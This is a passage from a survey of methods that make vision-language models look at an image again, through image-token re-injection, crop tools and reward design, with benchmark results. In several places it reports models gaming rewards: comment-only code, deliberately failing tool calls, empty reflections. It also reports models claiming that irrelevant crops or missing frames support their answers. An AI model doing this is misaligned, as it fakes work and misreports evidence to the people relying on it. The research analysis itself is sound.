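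But the effect is on the next token, which may have no bearing on the answer. Removing the image can also change the model's prediction even if the model wasn't using the relevant detail. The published curves average over whole responses, so they don't isolate the re-checks. The upper edge of the confidence band stays nearly flat while the average falls, and the researchers infer from this that dependence on the image recovers at re-checks. Measuring the distance just before and just after each "Let's check the image again" would have tested this directly.

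*Reflect to Inform* uses attention maps and the predictability of reflections as evidence that the model looks at the image again. In one map, attention moves from the background to a dustpan whose colour the model had got wrong. Predictability is measured as the average negative log-probability of the reflection's tokens given the preceding context. This is 1.08 for Visual Re-Examination and 0.66 for Semantic-back, and the paper interprets the higher figure as a sign of new visual evidence. But new evidence and invented details would both be harder to predict from the text, and the measure can't distinguish between them. The paper also shows that reflections without information gain almost disappear during training, but this is close to what the reward was set up to encourage.

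None of the three changes the picture at the re-check to see whether the answer changes with it. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* ran that test on 15 open models. They did not include Look-Back, Reflection-V or Visual Re-Examination, but they did include two other reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of these, VL-Rethinker-7B, was trained with reinforcement learning to reflect on its answers. It scored 56.8% when the picture was not swapped, compared with 48.6% for its starting model. After a swap, it scored 27.5%, compared with 29.4% for the starting model. Training had improved its accuracy on the questions but not its ability to notice that the picture contradicted its text. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) classes VL-Rethinker as a method of textual reflection and Look-Back as one of visual reflection,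 so Look-Back might well do better on the swap test, though its accuracy gains alone can't establish that.

Models also correct errors without writing out a check. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) examined reasoning that began from a wrong statement and still reached the right answer. Silent recoveries made up 55% or 61% of these cases, and explicit corrections appeared in 21% or 26%, depending on which of two models labelled them. A reward for visible checks would miss most of these recoveries.

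### Training on the difference the image makes

A more direct approach builds the training signal from the image's effect on the model's predictions. *OPD-Aha* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answer and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. During training, the teacher also receives extra visual evidence, such as an enlarged view of the relevant region, which the student never receives.

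However, the teacher must also read the student's text, which can mislead it. Qiu and colleagues took failed answers and gave the teacher increasing amounts of the student's mistaken reasoning. Near the midpoint of the response, the teacher began to favor the wrong answer too, despite its better view of the image. Their predictions then matched, so the training signal vanished where the student most needed correction.

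The image still had an effect on the teacher, which the researchers could measure by running it twice on the same text, once with the real picture and once with a blank one in the picture's average colour. They train the student toward

q(v) ∝ p⁺(v) · (p⁺(v) / p⁰(v))^β

where p⁺(v) is the teacher's probability for token v with the real picture, p⁰(v) is the probability with the blank one, and β sets the strength of the correction (4 in the main results). Suppose the lifebuoy is white and the student has been reasoning about an orange one. With the blank picture, the teacher gives "orange" a probability of 0.90, and with the real one 0.60. "Wait" gets 0.04 either way. The odds of "orange" against "wait" are 15 to 1 before the correction and about 3 to 1 after it. The picture has done nothing to promote "wait", but it has made the alternative less attractive.

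Qiu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Just before a reflection, the correction lowered the total probability of words such as "wait" and "actually", but it lowered the probability of the mistaken continuation more. The trained student models interrupted themselves more often, although they were not rewarded for it. Compared with matched positions in answers without an interruption, the tokens after an interruption depended less on the earlier text and, after a short delay, more on the image. The method beat standard distillation on all six benchmarks, including V* and both versions of HR-Bench, with average gains of 4.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.2 points for a 9-billion-parameter model.

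Of the look-back methods here, this one has the training signal most closely tied to visual dependence, because training rewards or penalises each token only according to how the picture affects it. Giving the teacher a better view is risky, however. If the lifebuoy's colour is missing from the student's image tokens, the student can learn to doubt itself or to guess, but it cannot learn to read the colour. Measuring how much the tokens after "wait" depend on the picture also does not show whether the final answer would change to match an altered picture.

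*Recompute or Reuse?* instead limits the influence of the earlier text, without any training. It adds a user message asking for a fresh answer from the current image, then stops that message and the new response from attending to the old reasoning. In swap tests on five Qwen models, the share of answers matching the new picture rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, and the share repeating the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. A version that only changed the prompt gave no reliable gain. This is hard to reconcile with the large recovery that *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* obtained from a user's instruction, since both papers tested Qwen3-VL-8B. The exact wording may matter more for a user's instruction than for the model's own re-checks.

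The old reasoning also makes errors harder to correct when the picture hasn't been swapped. On errors that four Qwen3-VL models made on their own, keeping the mistaken reasoning in the context lowered the correction rate by 18 to 26 points. The 32B instruct model corrected 42.3% of its errors with the reasoning in context and 61.4% without it. Blocking attention to the old reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct reading, however. In the swap test, the share of answers that matched neither picture rose from about 26% to about 43% with the block, although each model had answered both versions correctly when it saw them separately.

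## Feeding image tokens back into the chain of reasoning

Re-injection inserts image tokens into the context again partway through the reasoning, directly before the text that should use them. A look-back instead leaves the image tokens in their original position, before everything the model has written. Re-injection methods differ in how much of the image they insert, what triggers the insertion, and whether they encode the pixels again or reuse vectors already computed.

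### Returning the whole image

Sun and colleagues proposed take-along visual conditioning after finding that QVQ-72B-Preview relied little on the image past the halfway point. Midway through an answer, the system clears the model's stored vectors, writes a bridging sentence such as "Let me see the image again", and places the image tokens after the reasoning so far. It first averages each 4 × 4 block of image tokens into one so that the image doesn't crowd out the reasoning.

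The researchers trained Qwen2-VL on about 200,000 reasoning traces from QVQ, with the image and the bridging sentence inserted. Fine-tuning on the traces without insertions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 33.9 to 38.3, and the full method raised it to 43.2. A model trained with the insertions but not shown the image again at test time reached 41.4, so the returned tokens account for only 1.8 points of the gain. In a model without that training, returning the image at test time added 2.7 points.

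The averaging made almost no difference to the score, which was 43.1 with all the image tokens returned and 43.2 with a sixteenth as many. In the harbour photograph, a 4 × 4 average would blend the token that covers the lifebuoy with fifteen tokens of rail, hull and water. Either coarse image tokens are enough for mathematical figures, or the model makes little use of the returned tokens.

In *Qwen Look Again*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the model decide when to see the image again. Whenever the model writes the marker that opens a reflection, the system inserts a copy of all the image tokens just before the marker. To get a model that reflects at sensible moments, they first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a variant of GRPO that rewards correct answers, the right format and an average reflection length near 100 tokens. They then used that model to generate 40,000 traces, corrected them,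 and fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them, this time with the image tokens copied in before each reflection.

The length reward is 1 − |L/N − 100|/100, where L is the total length of the reflections in tokens and N is their number. During this training, the model began to write some empty reflections, which Chu and colleagues interpret as a spontaneous awareness that it should look again. The length reward could be a simpler explanation, because a 200-token reflection and an empty one average 100 tokens and so together earn the full reward.

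On MMMU, the starting model scored 58.6, a version with text-only reflections 58.8, and the version with copied image tokens 60.3. Copying had a much larger effect on invented objects. With text-only reflections, 8.7% of the objects mentioned in image descriptions weren't in the picture, compared with 3.7% with copying. Both figures cover only the model's final conclusion, and the measure is sensitive to length, so shorter conclusions might explain part of the drop. Training also matters, since the starting model's MMMU score fell to 57.2 when the researchers only prompted it to reflect and inserted the copies.

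A second version returns only the image tokens that have received the most attention from the text so far. Returning the top half gave 59.1 on MMMU, but returning the top quarter gave 55.6, which is worse than returning nothing. The same happened on the other three benchmarks in that comparison. The inserted tokens therefore affect the answer, but they can make it worse. One possible reason is that this rule favours regions the model has already attended to, so if it has attended to the wrong object, the top quarter may contain little else. If the model was trained only with half of the tokens, the smaller selection may also have been unfamiliar input.

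### Choosing which tokens to return

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *v1*, trained a model to point at the image tokens it wants back. At every step, the model scores each word it could write next. Their version also scores each image token:

sₖ = (W_q h) · (W_k cₖ) / √D

Here h is the model's current internal state, cₖ is the k-th image token, W_q and W_k are matrices learned in training, and D is the length of the vectors. The model uses these scores to choose between words and image tokens. If it chooses an image token, that token's vector becomes the model's next input, and the model can point again to copy the rest of a region.

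The 300,000 training examples came from Sun and colleagues' traces. A language model marked where the reasoning refers to something visible, and an automatic procedure used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to find the matching region. In 100 of the trained model's outputs, human raters judged 82.7% of the selected regions correct, but only 55.7% complete. In one failure, the model's reasoning called for an 8 × 8 grid, but the model selected only the top-left quarter.

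On MathVision, a benchmark of competition mathematics with figures, the model scored 34.5, against 23.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 25.3 for the trained model with pointing disabled. Across three mathematics benchmarks, the model with pointing disabled averaged 39.6, well below the 45.3 of the model it started from. Removing the copied tokens seems to have disrupted a model that had learned to reason with them, so the comparison with pointing disabled overstates what they add. The "text-only" model in the main results doesn't resolve this, because its listed scores are those of Sun and colleagues' full method, which re-injects the image itself and started from the older Qwen2-VL. A model trained on the same traces with the pointers taken out would be a fairer comparison.

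Software can also use the model's attention to choose which image tokens to feed back, without any training. In *Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), it waits for the model to end a line, finds the image tokens that the line break attends to most, and inserts them before the next line. With Qwen2-VL-7B, it inserts 16 tokens at a time. Given one worked example in the prompt, that model scored 46.0 on M3CoT, compared with 42.5 when it reasoned in text alone and 45.4 when it answered without reasoning. Wang, Ji and Ye found a weakness in this method and corrected it in LPAVR, the newest method of this kind (*Lookahead Prediction-Guided Adaptive Visual Refocusing for Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, 2026).

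The weakness is that attention at a line break reflects what the model has just written, while the next line may concern something else. Wang, Ji and Ye compared the inserted tokens with those the next step needed, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together. The median was 0.16, which for two sets of 16 tokens means four or five in common.

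LPAVR therefore has the model draft up to six tokens ahead and records which image tokens the draft attends to. If the image tokens selected earlier account for less than a quarter of that attention, the system discards the draft, inserts the newly selected image tokens and lets the model continue. On M3CoT, Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.5 with text-only reasoning, 72.7 with Gao and colleagues' selection and 74.1 with LPAVR. Gemma-4-12B scored 76.1, 77.3 and 81.6 under the same three conditions.

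For Qwen3.5-9B, a selection that mostly missed what the next step needed still gave about two thirds of the gain. Always using the look-ahead selection, instead of switching between the two, also gave 72.7. On MMStar, a general benchmark of visual understanding, it scored 73.7, against 71.4 for the older selection. Inserting the right region helps on some tasks, but part of the benefit seems to come from inserting any image tokens at all.

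Ghosal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VisRef*, choose tokens by comparing them with the text of the latest reasoning step. They want tokens that match the text but don't duplicate one another, so they look for the set with the largest determinant of a similarity matrix. For two tokens, this is

det = r₁² r₂² (1 − s²)

where r₁² and r₂² measure how well each token matches the text, and s is how similar the tokens are to each other. Suppose two tokens on the lifebuoy each have a relevance of 4 and a similarity of 0.95. Their determinant is about 1.6. A lifebuoy token paired with a crane token of relevance 2 and similarity 0.1 gets 7.9, so the method prefers that pair. This spreads the selection over the picture, which offers some protection when the text describes the wrong object.

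VisRef repeats the selection after each reasoning step until the model is confident enough in its answer. On MathVision, it raised the score of SAIL-VL2, an open reasoning model, by 7.5 points over ordinary reasoning and by 5.4 points over prompting the model to reflect further in text. The second comparison is more useful because it controls for the benefit of thinking longer. Selection also saves time, since returning every image token at each step made another model 2.3 times slower than text-only reasoning.

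### Encoding again or copying stored vectors

The methods above insert the vision encoder's output, and the language model processes it again at its new position. Copying the vectors that each layer of the language model stored when it first read the image takes less compute. But the model computed those vectors before it wrote any reasoning, so they can't reflect that reasoning. Gao and colleagues tried both methods, and copying stored vectors scored 0.5 to 1.3 points lower in all six comparisons.

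Stored vectors also carry their old position. *Adaptive Visual KV Cache Reuse for Efficient Multi-Turn Iterative Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that inserting them unchanged can make a model repeat the same tokens in a loop. It fixes this by recalculating the position part of each vector for the new place, but doesn't update the content. *Kamera* (2026) goes further by storing a version of each image computed with nothing before it, plus a small correction for the effect of the preceding context.

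To recover detail that the first encoding lost, the system has to keep the original pixels and encode them again.

### Retrieving earlier images in their original form

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built software that feeds image tokens back into a model's chain of reasoning as it plays visual games. The software stores every frame the game produces. The model can request any stored frame, or an enlarged region of one, and the software encodes the result as a new image. The model can also request the exact colour values of chosen pixels.

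They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out unstated rules by acting. The score compares the number of actions with that of first-time human players. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 100.00 with VISTA, up from 40.68 with the organisers' software. Retrieval can't take credit for that whole difference, because the organisers' software gave the model each frame as a grid of numbers instead of an image, and the model ran at a lower reasoning effort. Han and colleagues broke down the gain for a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one change at a time:

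| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Organisers' software, frames as text | 13.33 |
| Frames as images | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Written notes | 70.05 |
| Stored frames and retrieval | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 |

Retrieval added 24 points, 28% of the total gain, while showing the model images at all added 34. The gain from retrieval is still impressive, because the model had previously received up to seven frames per action automatically, whereas with retrieval it received only the last one and had to retrieve the rest. But the games were public before the models' release, so the models may have trained on them.

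Much of this benefit probably comes from retrieving earlier frames that have dropped out of the context during a long game, which a re-check of a single photograph doesn't need. Enlarging a region of a game frame also adds no detail, since the frames are only 64 × 64 pixels. Han and colleagues' test on 39 puzzles about mazes and tangled lines is a closer comparison because each puzzle has one still image. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 63.2%, but the model could both enlarge regions and read pixel values, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

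### Re-injecting a different image of equal length

Re-injection guarantees that image tokens are present and recent, but not that the model uses them. Chu and colleagues give a formal argument that inserting image tokens increases attention to the image, but it assumes that every token contributes equally, so it amounts to counting tokens. In the earlier example of evenly spread attention, a second copy of the image would raise the image tokens' share from 32% to 49%, but so would the same number of tokens from an unrelated photograph.

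Worryingly, some trained methods reportedly lose little accuracy when the images inserted during reasoning are removed. Wang, Ji and Ye cite a 2026 position paper by Yang, Zhu and Huang for this finding.

Most of the ablations above turn re-injection off or change how many tokens return. Turning it off also removes the extra positions at which the model can compute before writing the next word, and sometimes the bridging sentence. Gao and colleagues came closer to testing whether the tokens' content matters when they put random patches into the worked example in the prompt. On M3CoT, Chameleon-7B's score fell from 32.3 to 30.6, still above the 29.2 it scored without insertions. But during the model's own reasoning, the method still inserted the patches that received the most attention.

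A better control inserts a different image with the same pixel dimensions at the same point, after the same bridging sentence, so that the number and layout of the tokens stay the same. If the model does as well with the wrong image as with the right one, the gain came from something other than the image's content. If its score falls to the level it reaches without re-injection, the content of the right image explains the gain. A score below that level would mean that the wrong image misled or disrupted the model.

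Re-injecting an unrelated photograph is a weak test, since a model may ignore a picture of a kitchen when the question is about a ferry. An edited copy of the original image is harder to dismiss. Suppose the original shows a harbour with an orange lifebuoy and the re-injected copy shows a green one. If the model then answers "green", it must have used the re-injected tokens. If it still answers "orange", the colour could have come from the earlier text or from the original image, which may still be in the context. Changing the original as well, as in the swap tests, distinguishes between those two sources.

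Methods that return selected tokens also need a comparison with an equal number of tokens drawn at random from the correct image. This tests whether the selection matters, since the comparison with a different image only tests whether the picture does.

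## Giving the model a crop-and-zoom tool

A crop-and-zoom tool cuts out a region the model selects, enlarges it and returns it as a new image, called the returned crop. If the tool cuts from the original file, it can recover detail lost when the system shrank the image, which a look-back or copied image tokens can't do.

### One call from start to finish

DeepEyes, the crop-and-zoom model that Zheng and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has a prompt describing a single function. The function takes a box, given as the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges, and an optional label. In the harbour example, where the model has a 1,000 × 750 copy of a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph, a call could run like this:

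1. The model writes the function's name, the box [620, 410, 720, 485] and the label "lifebuoy" between two markers that open and close a tool call.
2. The engine, the software that runs the model, pauses the writing at the closing marker. It multiplies the box by four to match the original photograph, which gives a region of 400 × 300 pixels.
3. The engine cuts that region from the original and enlarges it, and the vision encoder turns it into image tokens.
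4. The engine appends those tokens to the context, directly after the call.
5. The model continues writing, with the whole photograph, its own text and the returned crop all in context. It can answer or make another call.

Zheng and colleagues leave the returned crop's tokens out of the training loss because the model didn't generate them. The model learns where to crop and what to write afterwards, but not to predict the crop itself.

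Systems differ in how they express the box. The zoom tool in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses coordinates from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the image's size. *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses coordinates from 0 to 1 and lets the model crop an earlier crop as well as the original image.

### What a crop costs

Qwen2.5-VL produces one image token for each 28 × 28 pixel patch, so a 3,840 × 2,160 image takes about 10,600 tokens, while a 448 × 448 crop takes 16 × 16 = 256. Forty such crops use fewer tokens than a second copy of the whole image. But if the model received the whole image at full size, the cropped region already had about 256 tokens in it.

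Input limits affect both how many tokens zooming uses and how much it helps. Lai and colleagues started with a model that had a 32K-token context and a default limit of about 12 million pixels per image. An image at that limit takes about 15,300 tokens, so two would nearly fill the context. They lowered the limit to 2 million pixels, or about 2,550 tokens, which leaves room for up to a dozen images.

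Under the lower limit, the system shrinks the 3,840 × 2,160 image to about 1,890 × 1,060. The region in the 448 × 448 crop then takes up only about 62 tokens. Cropping it from the original gives the model four times as many tokens and restores detail lost in the shrinking. However, the model has to find the object in the shrunken image to know where to crop, and the shrinking makes that harder. If the engine also enlarges every crop to the limit, each one uses 2,550 tokens, however small the region was.

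### How models learned to crop

Early systems, such as Wu and Xie's 2023 search system and ZoomEye, cropped by a fixed procedure. ZoomEye explores an image as a tree of regions. In April 2025, OpenAI presented its o3 model under the title "Thinking with images". o3 decides during its reasoning when to crop an image, and it can also rotate the image or raise its contrast. OpenAI did not disclose how this worked, so several groups tried to reproduce the behavior in open models.

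Fixed procedures were a strong baseline. On V*, Zheng and colleagues list 90.6% for ZoomEye with a 7-billion-parameter model, slightly above DeepEyes at 90.1%. DeepEyes did better on the 4K version of HR-Bench, scoring 75.1% to ZoomEye's 69.6%.

A model that hasn't been trained to use a crop tool uses it badly. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) described their tools to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the prompt. The model used them in 20.2% of training rollouts, and 40.6% of those uses ended in an error. Rollouts with tools were right 23.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% for those without. Reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward therefore tends to make tool calls rarer before the model has learned to use them well. The four open systems below deal with this in different ways.

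| System | Cold start | Extra reward for cropping | Number of calls | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | None | Bonus if the answer is right | Up to 6 | Fixed crop function |
| Pixel Reasoner | 7,500 traces | Bonus while tool use is rare | Penalty after the first | Crop function and video-frame selection |
| Mini-o3 | About 6,000 traces | None | Up to 6 in training, 32 in tests | Fixed crop function |
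| Thyme | About 500,000 examples | None in the final version | Several, with a cap | Python code |

DeepEyes can do without a cold start partly because of how its developers chose the training questions. They kept questions about small details only if a model could solve them when given the correct region, so a good crop was likely to lead to a right answer early in training. The bonus goes to rollouts that contain at least one crop and end in a right answer. Without a bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. With a bonus for any crop, whether or not the answer was right, it kept cropping at a low, steady rate. Both variants scored 87.4% on V*, compared with 90.1% for the final version. The bonus is the same wherever the crop box lies, a weakness that process rewards for the region are meant to fix.

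Su and colleagues call their bonus a curiosity reward. The total reward for a rollout is

r′ = r + 0.5 · max(0.3 − p, 0) · c + 0.05 · min(1 − n, 0)

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, p is the share of the question's eight rollouts that use a tool, c is 1 if this rollout uses a tool and 0 if not, and n is the number of tool uses. If only one rollout in eight uses a tool, it gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) ≈ 0.09. Once three in eight do, the bonus disappears. Each use after the first lowers the reward by 0.05.

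Without the curiosity reward, tool use fell from about 55% of rollouts to zero within 240 training steps. With it, tool use dipped, levelled off and then climbed to about 80%. The curiosity reward can't account for most of that climb, since it is zero when tool use is above 30%. More likely, the model had become good enough at cropping that doing so raised its outcome reward. The two versions differed less in accuracy than in tool use. The finished model scored 84.3% on V*, while the version that had stopped using tools scored 81.1%.

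Thyme (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), also trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes a short program instead of specifying a crop box. The program can crop, enlarge, rotate and raise contrast in one step, but a single stray character can make it fail. During reinforcement learning, the developers therefore turned off random sampling while the model wrote code and kept it on for the reasoning. They also tried rewarding code that ran successfully, but dropped the reward because the model wrote more code than it needed, including blocks that contained only comments.

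Mini-o3 is designed for long searches. Lai and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning without a cold start, but the model gave short answers with few crops. For the cold start, they wrote six example searches by hand, had an existing vision-language model imitate them on new questions, and kept about 6,000 traces that ended in correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning on 4,000 questions about small objects among many distractors and 4,000 easier ones from DeepEyes's training data. On the hardest part of their own test set, Mini-o3 scored 48.0%, compared with 35.1% for DeepEyes. Its accuracy kept rising as they raised the turn limit from 4 to 32, although the limit during training was 6. By their count, DeepEyes uses its tool only about once per question on the 4K version of HR-Bench.

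V* scores from different papers are not comparable enough to rank these systems. Pixel Reasoner scores 84.3% in its own paper, 80.6% in the paper by Zheng and colleagues, and 86.3% in the one by Lai and colleagues, who average 32 runs per question. In Lai and colleagues' tests, DeepEyes falls to 83.3%, below Pixel Reasoner, and Mini-o3 scores 88.2%.

The newer Qwen3-VL has a built-in zoom tool, and its results depend even more on the set-up. In *VIRC*, Wang, Li and colleagues measured 41.9% on V* for the 8-billion-parameter instruct version with the tool on. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* lists 74.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B as an ordinary baseline. A gap that large is probably due more to a mismatch between the model and the test software than to any harm from cropping. Anyone adding a tool to an existing model should also test the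 model with the tool off.

### Searching for a detail and re-checking an answer

Most training with a crop-and-zoom tool teaches a model to search. For example, if the model can't make out a lifebuoy's colour in the shrunken photograph, it requests a crop and reads the colour there. In a re-check, the model has already written that the lifebuoy is orange and requests a crop to confirm it. The function call can be identical in both cases, so one has to check whether the text before the call already gives an answer.

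After a re-check crop, the model can answer correctly by repeating its earlier statement. It has no earlier statement to repeat after a search crop, although it can still guess, so a right answer there is better evidence that it used the crop. An accuracy score that mixes the two kinds of crop may therefore mostly reflect successful searches.

Two published failures show why the correctness of the final answer is a poor guide to whether a re-check used its crop. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, DeepEyes tentatively describes an awning as green, zooms in, repeats that color and zooms in again to check. The second box lands on something blue instead of the awning, and the model changes its answer to blue, which is wrong but appears to be based on the crop. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Thyme writes that a train's number is "clearly visible as 2001" and crops the image to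 confirm this. The crop shows an irrelevant region, yet the model writes that it confirms the number. The number is correct, but the crop seems to have contributed nothing to the answer.

The correction examples in the cold starts do not quite teach re-checking either. In 70% of Su and colleagues' image traces, the correct box comes after one or two boxes that miss the target, or after a box that is far too large. Zhang and colleagues include similar two-round examples. A model trained on these can learn to notice that a crop doesn't show the lifebuoy and try another region. That is useful, but the model is correcting where it looked, before it has stated a colour that could be wrong.

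Even this narrower skill can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that Thyme learned to make a poor first crop and then correct it, because the examples followed that pattern. They stopped this by training only on the last round. Su and colleagues instead excluded the wrong crop calls from the loss. When they left out the correction examples entirely, the model learned to collect the curiosity bonus by making tool calls that failed, then ignored the error messages and answered from its text.

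### Designs built for re-checking

In MIRROR, published in February 2026, every check starts with a stated answer. The model criticises that answer, has the relevant region of the image marked, and then revises the answer. It names what to check, such as "yellow liquid in left glass", and a separate model, Molmo-7B, locates it. The software draws a coloured point or outline there and returns the whole marked image. The loop ends when the model sets a flag that accepts the current answer.

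MIRROR therefore marks the image instead of cropping it. The mark can direct the model to the right lifebuoy and leaves the surroundings visible, but the lifebuoy has no more pixels than before.

The training data contain about 24,000 examples. To make the multi-turn ones, the developers had a vision-language model with the correct answers play both a student and a teacher. They kept a dialogue only if the student's score rose at every turn and ended at the maximum. A language model then rewrote the teacher's criticism as the student's own thoughts, such as "Upon closer inspection, I realize my previous answer was incorrect." As with Look-Back's examples, the checks come from a process that had access to the correct answer.

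Supervised training on these examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 75.4% to 83.8% on V*. Training on the same material formatted as plain questions and answers gave 78.0%, so the loop format seems to matter. On MM-Vet, a general benchmark of 218 questions, the trained model took at least one further round on 19.8% of them. The developers compared its first and final answers on that subset with those of an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B prompted to follow the same loop.

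| First answer → final answer | Prompted only | MIRROR |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Wrong → right | 28.5% | 69.0% |
| Right → wrong | 15.0% | 3.5% |
| Wrong → wrong | 28.5% | 2.5% |

This is a better way to report re-checks than a single accuracy figure, because it separates the wrong answers they correct from the right answers they make wrong. The subset has only about 43 questions, so the 3.5% is one or two of them.

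Training may have introduced some of the errors that MIRROR repairs. A net gain on 65.5% of the subset equals about 13 points on the whole benchmark. MIRROR's final score was 66.7, so its first answers would have scored around 54. That is below both the untrained starting model (56.6) and a version of MIRROR that answers without the loop (59.9). The calculation is rough because MM-Vet gives partial credit. But the training loss covers every turn, including the weaker first answers in the selected dialogues, so MIRROR may have learned to answer badly and then improve, much as Thyme did with its crops. Leaving the first answers out of the loss would test this.

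ViRC instead builds re-checks into long solutions to mathematics problems with diagrams. Its 100,000 training examples contain 281,248 crop calls, nearly three per example, along with 60,034 calls that display an image again and 11,492 that rescale one. Wang and colleagues labelled 38,226 steps as verifying and 9,682 as backtracking. A verifying step re-injects the whole original image and a backtracking step rescales it, so neither kind uses a crop.

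To build an example, they had a model solve each problem several times with the image at five scales, from a quarter of its original size to four times that size. They picked one scale at which the model often failed and another at which it did much better. From these they took two wrong solutions and one right one, cut each wrong solution off after its first error, and joined all three. They put a backtracking step after the error made at the worse scale, where the example switches to the better one. They put a verifying step after the error made at the better scale, where the example returns to the original image.

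The backtracking steps are more convincing examples of a re-check than the verifying steps, which add no new visual information. Backtracking changes the scale, giving the solver a view that led to better results. A program that already knew where the error was placed both kinds of step, so the examples show what to do after an error more clearly than how to notice one. Most of the crops neither backtrack nor verify. About 179,000 steps are labelled "reflecting", but they zoom further into an earlier crop and don't necessarily question an answer.

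The diagrams average only 431 × 409 pixels, or about 225 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, so these crops mostly isolate part of the figure instead of recovering lost detail. The training still carried over to large photographs, where ViRC's 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% on V*, up from 75.5%, and 37.7% on the hardest part of Lai and colleagues' test set, up from 23.9%. One concern is that the first training stage used 50,000 examples with the tools' outputs removed, so the model practised asking for a crop and then continuing without one. A second stage restored the outputs.

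### Misplaced boxes

The awning and train examples both involved a misplaced box, an error that sometimes comes from the software. In the harbour example, the model wrote its box in pixels of the 1,000 × 750 copy. If the engine reads the same numbers on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the horizontal position is still right, but the crop runs from 1,230 to 1,455 pixels from the top of the original instead of from 1,640 to 1,940. It misses the lifebuoy entirely, and the software reports no error. A quick way to catch this is to draw the boxes from a few dozen calls on the original images.

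Boxes can also extend past the edge of the image. Zhang and colleagues found this often enough in small models that their software trims such boxes automatically. Trimming lets the call go through, but it can hide how often the model points at the wrong place, so the software should record each time it trims a box.

The tool should report failed calls to the model. *InSight-o3* (2025) uses one model to reason and a second to find regions from a description. If the second finds no match, the first receives a message reporting this and suggesting a larger, clearly visible area. MIRROR, by contrast, passes on the unmarked image if its marking tool fails. Even a clear error message doesn't guarantee a sensible response. In one of Su and colleagues' failed runs on a video, the frame-selection tool returned an error and no frames, but the model went on to describe what the selected frames showed.

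### Crops that show too little

A crop that contains only an orange ring can't show whether the ring hangs on the ferry or on the boat behind it. Nor can a crop show how two objects are positioned relative to each other if it includes only one of them. The original image is still in context, so the model can in principle combine the two views, but it has to match the ring in the crop to the right blur in the original.

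Adding a margin around the box is a simple remedy. The zoom tool in *OpenVLHarness* (2026) takes a padding value along with the coordinates. In one call, the box is 68 units wide and the padding is 120, so the crop would be 308 units wide if the padding applies to both sides. When the engine enlarges every crop to the same size, a margin reduces the target's resolution because the target fills less of the crop. A wide crop followed by a tight one gives the model both the margin and the higher resolution, but requires a second call.

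To conclude that something is absent, the model has to check even more of the image. In one of Thyme's sample outputs, the model is asked how many awning-tricycles an image contains. It crops the lower-left corner, finds none and concludes that there are none in the whole image. Zhang and colleagues present this among their successful cases, but a crop of one corner can't rule out tricycles elsewhere.

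### Searches that never end

A model that can always ask for another crop may never answer. DeepEyes stops at six crops. Thyme's training also stops a rollout early if repeated passages make up more than half of its text. *Neos* (2026), which combines cropping with web search, allows 50 turns, then disables the tools and instructs the model to give its best answer from the evidence it has. *InSight-o3* sends a similar message when the model reaches its tool limit. Forced answers should be scored separately, since the model may fall back on its guess from before the first crop.

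How training treats unfinished rollouts affects how long a model searches. Ordinary GRPO gives a reward of 0 to a rollout that reaches the turn limit without an answer, the same as for a wrong answer, so training discourages long searches even if some were about to succeed. In Lai and colleagues' early training, more than 20% of rollouts were unfinished. They set the advantage of those rollouts to zero, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them. On the hardest questions, 14.2% of Mini-o3's right answers then took eight turns or more, compared with 1.1% without the change.

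The drawback is that Lai and colleagues' method also doesn't penalize a rollout that keeps repeating itself. It can't distinguish a search that needed one more crop from one that had cropped the same patch of water six times, although the boxes in the transcript would show the difference.

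## Rewarding the right region instead of the act of looking

DeepEyes' training gives the same bonus for a crop of the lifebuoy as for a crop of empty water, as long as the final answer is right. A process reward, which scores an intermediate step, can treat the two crops differently. Researchers have scored crops by where the box lies, by what the returned crop shows and by how the model's answer changes afterwards. All three methods improve on the bonus but can still reward a crop that the model ignores.

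### What a tool bonus reinforces

Suppose the model answers the lifebuoy question eight times. A right answer earns 1, plus 0.5 if the model made at least one crop. Two rollouts crop the lifebuoy and read its colour correctly. Two crop a patch of water and answer correctly from their first impression. Two answer correctly without cropping, and two answer wrongly. The mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so GRPO gives all four rollouts with crops an advantage of +0.82. The correct answers without a crop get zero, and the wrong answers get −1.63.

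Useful crops still earn more reward than useless ones on questions that the model can't answer without them. On questions it can answer from the whole photograph, any crop earns the bonus, so the reward doesn't train the model to place the box carefully.

Removing the bonus tends to end cropping, as it did with DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. *From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on outcomes alone. When each zoom was rewarded instead, the model zoomed more often, but its crops were no better placed.

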